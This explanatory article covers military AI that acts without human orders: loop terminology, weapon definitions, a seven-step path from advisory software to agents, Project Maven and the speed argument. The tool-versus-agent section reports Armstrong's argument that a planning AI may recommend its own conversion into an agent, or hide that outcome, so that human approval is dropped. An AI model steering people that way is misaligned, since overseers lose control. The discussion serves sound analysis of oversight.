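# Military AI that acts without waiting for human instruction, and the argument from speed

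## What acting without an order means

Military artificial intelligence is software that armed forces use for work such as reading radar and camera feeds, sorting intelligence, planning supply and guiding weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in its *FAQ*, lists autonomous weapons and decision-support systems as separate uses, alongside cyber operations, logistics and surveillance. A decision-support system sorts information or proposes actions for a commander, who decides. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) dates such systems to the 1970s. The controversy is about software that also starts actions itself. Its supporters argue mainly that missiles, drones and cyberattacks will increasingly leave too little time for a person to approve each step.

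An imaginary air-defence headquarters has one radar picture and two missile batteries. An officer types "what is that track?" and the software answers that it is probably a cruise missile, forty kilometres out and less than three minutes from the fuel depot. The software does nothing more until the officer acts. This is a question-answering system, which gives information or advice only when a person asks for it. After an upgrade, the software classifies the track when it appears and fires an interceptor from the nearer battery. The officer first learns of the missile from a line on the screen that gives the interceptor's launch time and reports that the missile was destroyed.

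The upgraded version may have the same radar and classifier as the original, but its software acts on its own initiative, meaning it starts an action because of what it has observed, without a fresh human order for that action. A machine doesn't need wishes or plans to have initiative in this sense, since even a smoke alarm has it, and the action need not involve force. Wood and colleagues describe MetaConstellation, a Palantir data platform that, according to the company, answers questions in plain English and also sends alerts without being asked when conditions the user has set are met.

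A human gave the upgraded system permission to fire, but the order covered a class of tracks, and a commander may have issued it weeks earlier. This is delegation, which means giving a system authority in advance to take a class of actions, such as engaging anything that flies low and fast towards the depot without a friendly transponder code. Armies have long delegated to people in much the same way. Simonetti and Tripodi (2020), in *Automation and the Future of Command and Control*, trace the practice to the Prussian field marshal Helmuth von Moltke, who wanted commanders to work from general directives instead of detailed orders. But Moltke relied on subordinates who could notice that a directive no longer fitted the situation, whereas a software rule applies to whatever matches it.

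Military writers describe the officer's role by its place in a loop. With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person approves the particular action. For example, the software picks the track and aims the launcher, but an officer must press a key to fire. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it, as when a launch follows in eight seconds unless the officer presses "hold". With a human out of the loop, the system acts with no person able to intervene in time. These are not agreed legal classes, as Outlook India noted in an October 2026 explainer, and real control depends on design, deployment and whether the operator can step in before the engagement. An officer with eight seconds to press the hold button is on the loop, but one with only half a second is effectively out of it.

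### Who starts an action, and who can stop it

People who use the loop labels often merge the question of who starts an action with the question of who can still stop it, but the two can have different answers.

A system can start actions on its own and still be stoppable. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, defines a category for this. An "operator-supervised" autonomous weapon selects and engages targets by itself, but its design lets operators intervene and end engagements "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". Even then, the operator may be able to stop only some actions. A hold button in the imaginary headquarters prevents the next launch but may not stop an interceptor already in the air.

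People can also lose the ability to stop an action they approved. For example, a pilot might pick out one tank, get clearance and release a homing missile that has no data link. Even by the strictest reading, this attack has a human in the loop, but nobody can call it off after release, even if a bus pulls up beside the tank. The same may be true of Ukraine's new interceptor drones. The country's defence ministry said in June 2026, as Outlook India reports, that the operator selects the target and gives the command to engage, after which the drone can guide itself to the incoming aircraft and attack it. Whether the operator can still call off the attack will depend on a radio link, which jamming can cut.

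In the most worrying cases, software chooses the target and nobody can intervene. The Ukrainian drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy claims that ten drones, cut off from their communications link, used onboard AI to identify and attack targets and killed Russian soldiers, according to *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* in Homeland Security News Wire. That account rests on his word. The evidence is better for a Russian drone that killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on July 6, 2026. According to Outlook India's summary of a New York Times investigation, operators directed the drone to the station and its software then picked the exact object to hit, apparently propane tanks. Homeland Security News Wire adds that the drone had cameras and an Nvidia chip but apparently no antenna for contact with an operator. These findings come from Ukrainian commanders,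 drone specialists and people who examined the wreckage, and Russia has not publicly confirmed them. If they are right, "out of the loop" is a fair label because software chose what to hit and no one could have stopped the drone on its way in, but the label obscures the fact that people started the attack and chose the place.

### The OODA loop and the kill chain

The argument from speed relies on a model of decision-making by John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel. His OODA loop has four steps: observe, orient, decide, act. In the headquarters, observing means collecting radar returns, camera images and a telephone call from the coastguard. Orienting means using these to work out whether the object is a missile, an airliner or a flock of birds, and where it is going. Deciding means choosing to fire, warn, wait or do nothing. Acting means launching, and the results provide new observations that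 restart the cycle. Soldiers use the model to talk about tempo, since a side that completes its cycle sooner can change the situation while the other side is still responding to the old one.

Software can help at every step. Wood and colleagues place decision-support systems mainly in observing and orienting, where they parse raw intelligence and combine scattered data, and then in deciding, where they generate and rank possible courses of action. Simonetti and Tripodi expected automation to make observing, orienting and acting much faster, while the decision would go on needing human judgement and experience. (They put that human "on the loop", though a person who makes the decision is in the loop as defined above. Usage is loose across this literature.)

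Their forecast implies that the officer's decision will become the main source of delay, even though the officer is no slower than before. To use invented figures, if a cycle takes 100 seconds, including 20 for the decision, and automation cuts the other 80 seconds to 8, the decision will take 20 seconds out of 28. Its share of the cycle rises from 20 per cent to about 71 per cent, and anyone who wants a still faster cycle has only the decision left to shorten. Simonetti and Tripodi report that some writers call the eventual result "hyperwar", in which human decisions almost vanish from the loop.

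A kill chain follows a single target. A person or machine finds the target, tracks it, selects a means of attack, strikes and assesses the result. According to Outlook India, Ukraine's defence ministry describes AI as a way to improve this chain by helping human operators recognise targets and decide sooner. The chain ends once the target is destroyed, whereas Boyd's loop continues as long as the fighting, and a busy headquarters may have dozens of chains open during one turn of the loop. The decision window is the time between tracking a target and the last moment at which a strike would still work. It may be weeks for a fixed bridge, but for the cruise missile above it is somewhat less than three minutes, because the interceptor needs time to fly.

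### Three levels of delegation

What a commander hands over can be much larger or smaller than the firing of one interceptor.

The smallest grant of authority lets a weapon engage a target without a human order. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) points out that the usual definition of an autonomous weapon covers mundane, decades-old platforms. Counter-rocket, artillery and mortar systems, which shoot down incoming projectiles, are a standard example.

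A larger grant of authority lets a battle-management system assign weapons to targets. If six missiles are approaching and two batteries have four interceptors between them, whoever assigns the interceptors decides which two missiles get through, and therefore what is hit. Some software only advises at this level, nominating targets and ranking options for people to consider. US Central Command claimed more than 1,000 targets struck in the first 24 hours of Operation Epic Fury against Iran in early 2026, and Homeland Security News Wire credits AI-assisted systems with part of that tempo. That is about one target every 86 seconds, though this rate does not measure how long any person looked at each target. In air and missile defence, software can make the assignment itself and launchers follow it. Directive 3000.09 accordingly has a provision for "networked defense", in which the weapon is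 not located at the installation it protects.

The broadest grant of authority would let a command system choose aims or operations, such as whether to defend the depot at all or whether to bomb the airfield the missiles came from. This is mostly something people propose or fear, rather than an existing product. Vendors advertise language models for advisory work such as drafting briefings and reports. The Pentagon's dictionary, which Simonetti and Tripodi quote, defines command and control as authority exercised "by a properly designated commander", which plainly means a person.

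Much confusion comes from applying evidence about one of these levels to another. A gun's reliability at hitting mortar shells over a base doesn't justify trusting software to choose a campaign, nor does a language model's reckless strategic advice justify switching off the gun. Wood and colleagues point out that a critique of one type of military AI will often not apply to another.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

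Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by ...". The definition explicitly includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A specific group can be, for example, one particular flight of enemy aircraft, but not a model of aircraft, so a missile sent to find any bomber of a given type is autonomous.

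In a semi-autonomous weapon, software may find, track and identify possible targets, rank the ones selected, and even time the shot, as long as the operator chooses the target. *A Refreshed Autonomous Weapons Policy Will Be Critical for U.S. Global Leadership*, from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), gives the example of loitering munitions that wait for the right moment to hit a target a person chose beforehand. Such munitions fall outside the American definition of an autonomous weapon.

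The ICRC similarly describes autonomous weapons as those that "select and apply force to targets without human intervention". After a person activates the weapon, its software compares sensor data from the surroundings with a "target profile", such as the shape of a military vehicle, and a match triggers a strike. The user therefore does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the precise time and place. In the ICRC's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*, Neil Davison, an adviser at the organisation, says that the vehicle or the victim triggers the strike, not the user. By that description, a landmine looks like a crude autonomous weapon, although the American directive excludes mines by name.

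Neither definition depends on advanced technology. The American categories rest mainly on the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets, according to the Congressional Research Service, which briefs the US Congress. Britain once used a far more demanding definition, published in 2011, which described systems able to understand "higher level intent and direction". Air University's *So Just What Is a Killer Robot* criticises that definition as unrealistic. Classification is also difficult because a weapon can move between categories when its crew changes the mode, as the Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive* illustrates with the counter-rocket systems mentioned above. States agreed on basic elements of an international definition only in September 2026, according to Outlook India.

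The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", with a senior review for some weapons. It does not require a human in the loop, though officials often cite it as if it did. Horowitz (2025), who was in charge of the policy at the Pentagon when the department revised it, makes this point in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

Both definitions leave out a command system that only issues orders. The directive does not cover cyber capabilities, however autonomous, or any system that is not a weapon system. The ICRC's definition requires that the system itself apply force. Suppose the headquarters software picks the airfield as a target and orders a crewed battery to strike it, and the crew enters the coordinates and fires. The software has applied no force, and an operator has, at least formally, selected the target. The ICRC's *Constant care must be taken to address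 bias in military AI* (2025) states that a mistaken identification by an autonomous weapon does direct harm, while one by a decision-support system does harm only if users act on it. The need for a user to act is a real safeguard when the crew checks the target, but a weak one when the crew treats a message from headquarters as an order, as crews normally should.

If the order goes straight to an unmanned launcher instead of a crew, the software and launcher together select and engage a target. Whether the definitions apply then depends on what counts as part of the "weapon system". In its 2025 report, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) distinguishes autonomous weapons, which are used only to carry out the mission, from decision-support systems, which are used in several phases of the targeting cycle. SIPRI acknowledges that this distinction can blur in practice.

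### Four positions

People who agree on the definitions above still disagree about what to delegate. Advocates of delegation hold that when there is too little time for a person to decide, authority given in advance is the only way to get a useful response. Defenders of human control hold that a person should decide on each use of force, even if that takes longer, because a person can judge situations that a target profile cannot describe and can be held responsible for the result. Those who fear accidental escalation worry less about a single strike than about two automated forces reacting to each other until a conflict has grown in a way that no government chose. Sceptics of the speed argument doubt that seconds matter so often in war, and suspect that a much larger claim rests on a few real cases, most of them in missile defence.

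## How a question-answering system comes to start actions

Armies may never face a single decision between software that answers questions and software that acts, which complicates the argument among the four camps. Six modest upgrades can turn an advisory system into one that pursues a commander's goal by itself, and a sensible officer might ask for any one of them.

A three-person cell might defend an air base against small drones with a radar, two cameras on masts, a radio jammer, a gun and a stock of interceptor drones. The radar would detect a typical intruder six kilometres out, and at 30 metres a second the drone would reach the parked aircraft in 200 seconds.

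### Seven steps in one air-base defence cell

At step one, the software answers when someone asks. The duty officer types "anything moving north of the runway?" and reads that there is one track, probably a quadcopter, 5.2 kilometres away. This saves her from comparing three screens, and she gives up little control because the software is idle until she types again. On a quiet night, however, nobody asks, so the software reports nothing.

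So in step two, she leaves the question running. The software now checks the radar feed every second and sounds an alert when the answer is yes, and nobody has to remember to ask. But the software also determines when she looks, so she never sees a track that falls just below the alert threshold. She is unlikely to feel this as a loss, because the question is still the one she wrote.

With only an alert, she must remember that the jammer is useless against drones that steer by camera, that the gun can't fire across the taxiway while fuel trucks are on it, and how many interceptors are left. At step three, the alert comes with a recommendation to try the jammer, then the gun. She gets a usable answer sooner, but she begins from the software's options instead of from the situation. She can easily overlook an option that isn't on the list, such as ringing the farmer who sprays the next field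 by drone. Still, she would have wanted advice anyway, and she is free to ignore it.

At step four, the software also drafts the order. It fills in the track number, the weapon, the firing arc and the warning to friendly aircraft, and she presses "approve". This may save 40 of her 200 seconds, and the text is what she would have typed herself. But typing the order made her read the track number a second time. She can now approve the order with one click, but needs a minute to change it.

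Step five keeps the same draft on the same screen and adds a ten-second countdown, which she sees only as a progress bar. If she does nothing, the jammer now switches on instead of staying off. This helps when she is on the telephone or when three drones arrive together. The case for the change will probably come from the cell's own log. She approved, say, 196 of the last 200 drafts, and she can still veto drafts like the other four. But the log can't show whether she would have caught those four within ten seconds. This upgrade is the most important of the six, and it moves her from in the loop to on the loop.

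After some months the commander notices that nobody has ever vetoed the jamming of a small drone inside the fence. He approves the whole class (no transponder, below 100 metres, inside the perimeter), and the countdown disappears. At step six the cell can deal with twenty drones at once, which no officer could do by clicking. But nobody looks at the particular case any more, so the rule must already allow for the base's own survey drone flying with a dead transponder. Granting the permission looks like a small step because the commander can withdraw it whenever he likes, but by the time he wants to, the cell may have shrunk from three people to one.

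At step seven the commander types "keep the runway open until Friday" and the software sets its own tasks. It turns a camera towards a road, sends a patrol drone beyond the fence to look for the launch site, and holds back interceptors for the night. Some of these are good ideas that nobody had thought to list. But the commander no longer has a list of every kind of action the software might take, as he did at step six. He can read only the goal and any limits he attached to it. Even this can seem like a small change, because each task uses equipment the software already controlled, and officers give goals to human subordinates every day.

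A military need not take the steps in order, or take all of them. Counter-rocket guns can operate at step six without ever having been part of a question-answering system. A single system can also be at several steps at once, because a step describes an action rather than a whole product. The cell's software might steer cameras without approval, jam signals unless an operator vetoes it, and fire the gun only after an operator clicks to approve.

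### How a model becomes an agent

A language model receives text as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each possible next token. A program picks one, adds it to the string and runs the model again until the answer is complete. The model does nothing between answers and keeps no record of the exchange.

Four pieces of fairly ordinary software turn a question-answering system into an AI agent, which is a model run in a repeating cycle with tools so that it can take steps towards a goal. A trigger, such as a clock or a radar contact, sends text to the model without anyone typing. Tools are programs that the model can call. The model still only writes text, but the surrounding software looks for lines in an agreed format and carries them out. Memory is a file whose contents go back into the model's input next time. The repeating cycle returns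 the result of each tool call to the model as new text, and the model writes the next line. This continues until the model's output marks the task as finished or the model reaches a limit.

In the cell, the radar reports track 41. The trigger sends the model the track's speed, height and heading, with a list of available tools. The model writes a request to point a camera. The software turns the camera, runs the picture through an image classifier and returns the words "quadcopter, carrying an object". The model then writes a request to jam. The next step depends on a settings file outside the model.

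| Step | What starts a run | What happens when the model names the jammer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Answers | The officer's question | She reads about it |
| 2. Alerts | A radar contact | Nothing, since the output is only an alert |
| 3. Recommends | A radar contact | She reads a recommendation |
| 4. Drafts | A radar contact | It switches on after she clicks |
| 5. Acts unless vetoed | A radar contact | It switches on after ten seconds unless she clicks |
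| 6. Acts within classes | A radar contact | It switches on at once if the track fits an approved class |
| 7. Sets its own tasks | A radar contact, a clock or a task the model wrote earlier | It switches on at once, within the commander's limits |

The same model can be used in every row, so an adviser can be turned into an agent just by changing its permissions. An inspector who compared the model before and after that change would find no difference.

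The rows are still not equally safe to use, because errors accumulate over a long run. If a model gets each action right 98 per cent of the time and the errors are independent, it gets ten in a row right only about 82 per cent of the time. Setting its own tasks for a week therefore requires a far more reliable model than answering a question does, even if the settings file permits both. A language model would be too slow for very fast work, such as hitting a mortar shell, so conventional fire-control software handles it. But that software also has triggers and permissions that someone can loosen in the same way.

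### The dispute over tools and agents

Writers on AI risk argued about this transition years before language models were good enough to matter. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, an AI-risk research group, for neglecting the difference between a tool and an agent. His example, in the passage known as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and shows the best one but leaves the driving to the user.

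Karnofsky wrote out the instructions that a tool and an agent would each follow. Both begin by calculating which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a data set D. The tool then summarises the calculation for the user, including the likely consequences of A and other actions that score well, while the agent executes A. He argued that programmers can choose the summary wherever they can separate the calculation from the step that follows, which he thought most or all modern software allowed. Such a tool has no goal of getting people to follow its advice, so he saw no reason to expect it to deceive them. He concluded that a very capable AI in "tool mode" could be extraordinarily useful and far safer than an agent.

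In the defence cell, the tool software recommends using the jammer and the agent software switches it on. Karnofsky was right that the two need to differ only in their last instruction. But a one-instruction safeguard is easy to remove, and his argument gives users no reason to keep it.

In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, called the proposal "non-self-modifying planning Oracles", an oracle being a system that only answers questions. The name points to a weakness in the Google Maps example. A driver can see that a route crosses a lake, but few officers could check a forty-stage air campaign by looking at it. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern repeats a related worry from the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong, that a tool's summary may leave out the drawback that matters most to people or present the plan in the most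 attractive light. Gwern adds that people check a tool less as they come to trust it, a tendency called automation bias.

In *Tools want to become agents*, Armstrong argues that a tool AI asked for a plan may recommend being turned into an agent. Suppose someone asks it for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources available. The best plans use those resources most effectively, and one of the resources is the AI itself, which is clever and possibly very powerful. So for almost any goal, the best plan is some version of "turn me into an agent with that goal", and this plan gets better the cleverer the AI is. The plan need not say this openly. It might have that result as a side effect, or lead people to consult the tool constantly and always do what it advises.

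Below the post, one commenter objected that a tool told to suggest a plan and then stop will stop. Someone replied that stopping doesn't help if people then carry out a plan that makes the tool an agent. Another commenter thought the argument required a system that can model changes to itself. The participants agreed on little, and one defender of the claim called it certainly true in a toy example but left open how far it generalises.

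The argument requires only that the system can score plans by how well they serve the user's goal, and that the plans it considers include changes to the system itself. Despite the paper's title, the system doesn't have to want anything. The software that recommends weapons in the defence cell doesn't meet the second condition, because it ranks a jammer, a gun and an interceptor, and removing the officer is not among its options. But if the commander asks a general planner how to shorten a 28-second cycle in which approval takes 20 seconds (the invented figures used earlier for the OODA loop), a competent one may well propose dropping the approval, as a human consultant might. Someone still has to agree to it. The system needs a goal of its own, meaning a preference about what happens after it has answered, only in the most sinister variant, in which the tool hides where its plan leads.

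Gwern's argument has an economic half and an intelligence half. The economic half rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much one slow step limits a whole process. If a person accounts for a fraction h of the total time, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/h times faster. Gwern's example is a trading algorithm whose human overseer causes half of the delay, so speeding up the rest can at most double its speed. In the 28-second cycle, the officer takes 20 seconds, so h is 20/28. Infinitely fast machines would make the cycle only 1.4 times faster, while removing the officer would make it 3.5 times faster. Gwern argues that as the machines get quicker, it can be worthwhile to replace the person even with an AI that is worse in many other respects.

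A question-answering system can come to start actions without having a goal of its own. Impatient users or a fast opponent are enough. Gwern's best evidence is "advanced chess", in which people play with computer help. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the software to catch blunders. Later, players chose among moves that several programs proposed. Gwern writes that from about 2007, human mistakes, including mouse slips, increasingly decided games, and people now mostly prepare openings.

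Chess is an easier test than defence, though, because every game ends in a result that nobody disputes. Players could therefore find out within a few years that the human had become a burden. A defence cell may see one serious attack in a year, and nobody scores it for rightly leaving a drone alone. An army could remove the officer because of an untested belief about speed. Gwern also concedes that law, fear of rare disasters and worry about failures that strike a whole fleet at once may slow or stop the adoption of agents, but insists that the pressure to adopt them will remain. This claim is weaker than a forecast of adoption. The pressure also varies between decisions, and Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, holds that people need not hand over the strategic ones.

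The intelligence half of the argument is that agents will also be better at answering questions. A system that can choose which data to collect, which experiment to run or how long to think will learn more than one that cannot. Gwern offers a short proof. An agent can always decline to act and so do whatever a tool does, which means it can match or beat the tool if it has enough data to learn when acting is useless. This is plainly true of the cameras in the cell, where software that can turn a camera towards track 41 will identify it better than software that waits for the drone to fly into view. But better identification is a reason to give the software authority only over the camera, not over a gun.

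Language models gained much of their ability by predicting a fixed body of text, without taking any actions. Gwern admits having considered the danger of agent-like planning inside a tool "mostly theoretical" until GPT-3, a language model from 2020, imitated agents well after training on text alone. Passive training can therefore produce a strong tool, which can then act as an agent whenever someone supplies the trigger and the permissions.

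One commenter under Armstrong's post described the progression from question-answerer to tool to agent as natural in ordinary process automation. Another asked how anyone would stop people from turning a tool into an agent through small additions that each look sensible to whoever makes them. This mundane explanation may be the most useful contribution to the dispute. It fits the defence cell best, and it doesn't require a rival, scheming or a superhuman planner.

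### From Project Maven to the Agent Network

The United States has documented its own movement along this path unusually well. In April 2017, Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work founded Project Maven with a two-page memo, *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (Department of Defense, 2017). Drones were recording more video than analysts could watch, so Work ordered algorithms for "object detection, classification, and alerts" to support the campaign against Islamic State. The project's chief told the Department of Defense that the immediate focus was 38 classes of objects. Software that alerts an analyst when one of these objects appears is at step two, so the programme skipped the question-answering stage.

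Its best-known product is the Maven Smart System, a targeting and command platform built mainly by Palantir. The fullest public description is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Computer-vision models draw yellow boxes around possible targets in satellite and drone imagery. A user selects one, and an algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or other assets that could strike it, with the time, distance and fuel each would need. The user picks an asset and orders the strike with a few clicks on the same screen, then watches the result. By this account, Maven has reached step three and much of step four, but a person chooses the target and the weapon.

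The gains look large, although most of the figures come from people with an interest in them. According to CSIS, an assessment of exercises in 2023 and 2024 found that a US Army corps using Maven with roughly 20 people matched a targeting cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 Iraq war. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, credits the system with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the Iran war. The number of users doubled between January and September 2026, to more than 100,000. The claims about speed are less clear. Stanley's *Written Statement for the Record* (2026), submitted to Congress in May, says on one page that targeting timelines shrink "from days into seconds" and on the next that they shrink "from weeks to hours". The two figures may describe different stages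 of the work, but he doesn't explain which.

Even at step three, the volume of recommendations can strain a person's role. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said in March 2026 that Maven can produce 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. If 20 people shared that output equally and did nothing else, each would have 72 seconds per recommendation. The hourly figure is a maximum rate, not a measured workload.

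Palantir has added language models to the same platform, much as the engineering account above would suggest. CSIS lists one tool for building assistants with access to an organisation's information and software, and another for building functions that run on language models. In a March 2026 demonstration, an agent received detections from drone sensors and recommended next steps. The Pentagon and Anthropic also quarrelled over permissions for Claude, the model already installed to supply Maven's language features. According to CSIS, Anthropic refused to accept "any lawful use" of Claude or to drop its restrictions on fully autonomous lethal weapons and mass domestic surveillance, and the Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk.

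Official plans widened in January 2026, when Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered seven "Pace-Setting Projects" in the AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's new name for the Department of Defense. One of them, Agent Network, was to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Hegseth told the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means the match between what an AI does and what its users intend.

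The June 25 launch announcement, the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, was more cautious. It describes agents that "continuously scan" intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds, in a network that "does not autonomously select or strike targets". Continuous scanning is step two and presenting options is step three, so by the official account the agents go no further than Maven already did. MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* reports that the first uses involve military decision-making and predictive targeting, with people in "supervisory roles". That phrase could describe an officer who approves each order or one who watches a countdown.

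The word "agent" is even less precise, because it is used for systems at different steps. Stanley told Congress that a department-wide platform had deployed more than 60,000 AI agents, but his examples were searches of the US legal code and guidance on the law of armed conflict. Those agents answer questions, which is step one. Defense One (2026) gives the example of an agent running a scheduled search, which is step two.

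Pentagon planners nevertheless include the later steps in their view of the future. Bloomberg reviewed a revision of the US military's targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April 2026 but did not publish. According to Bloomberg's report, carried by NDTV, a new chapter on the future predicts a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would put a person on the loop, at step five or six. The chapter adds that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems. Elsewhere the doctrine warns against over-reliance on AI output and holds commanders responsible whatever tool they use. A Pentagon official responded that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". This is compatible with the doctrine, since the official was describing the present and the chapter describes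 a possible future, but the scope of the official's assurance depends on who decides which decisions are critical and which are routine.

At least one action short of force, sending intelligence reports, may already be further along than strikes. Whitworth stated that by June 2026 Maven would begin sending commanders "100 percent machine-generated" intelligence, with no human involved in disseminating it, according to a news report reposted by SoylentNews. If that plan went ahead, sending those reports is at step six, while strikes remain at step three or four. CSIS describes human analysts as responsible for checking the labels that the AI produces, but under this plan an officer could approve a strike based on a report that no analyst had read or checked.

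A system's permissions can change long after it enters service, and monitoring it in service is one of the few ways to notice. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, surveyed officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects for an October 2026 report. Officials on three of the projects didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The sample is tiny, and some of the projects were at an early stage. But the office that teaches the Pentagon's guidelines for responsible AI had also filled only three of its 10 authorised posts by February, and the auditors thought it unlikely to fill the rest. Meanwhile, MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* reports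 that the department plans to have an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer by October 2027.

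## The case for letting machines act first

The Pentagon planners who expect AI to initiate actions give speed as their main reason, as do most advocates of delegation. They use the word to make two different claims. The deadline claim is that some threats arrive before a person can decide, so a defence that waits for approval will fail. This rests mostly on physics and covers few situations. The tempo claim is that when two sides keep responding to each other, the side that responds faster wins, even if no single move has a deadline. This could apply to nearly all of war, but it is much harder to test than the deadline claim.

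### The deadline argument

A missile that skims the sea stays hidden behind the curve of the Earth until it is close. A radar h1 metres above the water can detect a target at h2 metres from up to about 4.12(√h1 + √h2) kilometres away. Geometry alone would give 3.57 instead of 4.12, but the atmosphere bends radar waves slightly downwards, so they reach further. If a warship's radar is 20 metres above the water and the missile flies at 5 metres, the radar can't detect the missile until it is about 28 kilometres away, however powerful the radar is.

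The crew can't use all of that distance. If the radar needs 5 seconds to establish a track, and the interceptor must fly for 5 seconds to meet the missile 5 kilometres from the ship, the decision window is the time the missile takes to fly from the horizon to that point, minus 10 seconds. At 300 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound, the window is about 65 seconds. At 1,000 metres a second, it is about 13 seconds.

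In 65 seconds an officer can examine the track, check it against the list of friendly aircraft and speak to the captain. In 13 seconds she can read the screen and press a key. Her position gets much worse if several missiles arrive together. If eight cross the horizon at the same moment and she approves the interceptions one by one, at 5 seconds each, she needs 40 seconds to approve them all.

| Missile speed | Time from horizon to 5 km line | Decision window | Approvals that fit |
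|---|---|---|---|
| 300 m/s | 75 s | 65 s | 13 |
| 600 m/s | 38 s | 28 s | 5 |
| 1,000 m/s | 23 s | 13 s | 2 |

The operator finishes approving interceptions against the slowest salvo with 25 seconds to spare. When the missiles fly at roughly 450 metres a second, she has just enough time to approve all eight. She approves only two against the fastest salvo, and the other six missiles cross the line unopposed. Working faster wouldn't solve the problem, because eight approvals in 13 seconds would leave about 1.6 seconds for each, which is enough to press a key but hardly enough to judge anything.

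The officer could be given more time. Doubling the radar's height to 40 metres would extend the 13 seconds to about 20, enough for four approvals. A radar aircraft at 3,000 metres could detect the missiles from about 235 kilometres and give her more than three and a half minutes, but a captain can't count on having one overhead. The officer could also approve firing at the whole salvo with one key press, which takes 5 seconds and fits even the shortest window. This is a sensible compromise, but it authorises fire at whatever the software has put in the group, so she is in effect still delegating the choice of targets, a few seconds before launch instead of a few weeks.

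If the ship has no aircraft overhead and the missiles are fast, the argument is hard to resist. If an officer had to approve each interception separately, the ship would probably be hit six times, and the officer would have had no time to think about the decisions anyway. But the argument only supports letting software intercept objects of this kind at this range. It also doesn't support making the software ever faster, since if it reliably responds within the 13 seconds, there is no benefit to responding in two.

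### Defences that already fire by themselves

Navies and armies accepted this reasoning long ago. According to SIPRI's *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017), the earliest automatic air defence was the Mark 56, which Bell Laboratories and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology invented during the Second World War. By 2017 at least 89 countries had automatic air defences. Rapier, then Britain's main system, took 6 seconds from detecting a target to launching a missile. The fast missile in the example gives defenders almost 18 seconds for the same steps.

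The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that protects ships at close range, selects targets using a few simple checks. According to SIPRI, its control system checks whether an object is coming closer, whether its predicted path will hit the ship and how fast it is moving. The gun engages only objects within a speed range that the crew can adjust. In *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, submitted to a British parliamentary committee, Watts reports that British forces have run such defences within set limits for decades. He adds that the Phalanx can track up to six targets at once and, in its automatic mode, engage them itself.

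Larger systems let a commander choose between a human in the loop and a human on the loop. For Patriot, the American land-based missile defence, the choice depends on the threat and how soon it will arrive. Aegis, the combat system on many American warships, can attack as well as defend, but crews reserve its fully automatic mode for self-defence against anti-ship cruise missiles. SIPRI assumes that guns like the Phalanx normally run with a human on the loop, because they are the last line of defence, but cautions that public information about the rules is scarce.

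Tanks have even less time. An active protection system detects an incoming anti-tank rocket and fires a small charge or a burst of shot at it. A rocket launched from 100 metres away at 200 metres a second (invented but plausible figures) arrives in half a second, before a crew member could read a warning. Israel's Trophy system protected its tanks in Gaza in 2014, and Israeli forces reported far fewer losses of armoured vehicles than in the 2006 Lebanon war, though the two wars differed in other ways that also contributed. The United States, a pioneer of the technology, had still not formally fielded such a system by 2017. It was concerned about the very short reaction time and the danger of explosive countermeasures to nearby civilians and friendly soldiers, among other things. Because a person can't react in time, the machine has to do the firing, but the army must still judge whether firing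 is safe.

These defences are tolerable because their users decide so much beforehand. Limits on speed and trajectory exclude almost everything except incoming weapons. Crews load the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft to mark out zones where the system may fire. Some missile defences also query a target electronically, but this can only identify friends, and an aircraft that doesn't reply isn't necessarily hostile. The land version of the Phalanx engages only projectiles in the air, while the ship version can also fire at fast attack boats. SIPRI attributes this difference mainly to the greater risk of hitting the wrong thing on land. A commander switches the system on and can stop it. The limits sometimes fail, as when Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003.

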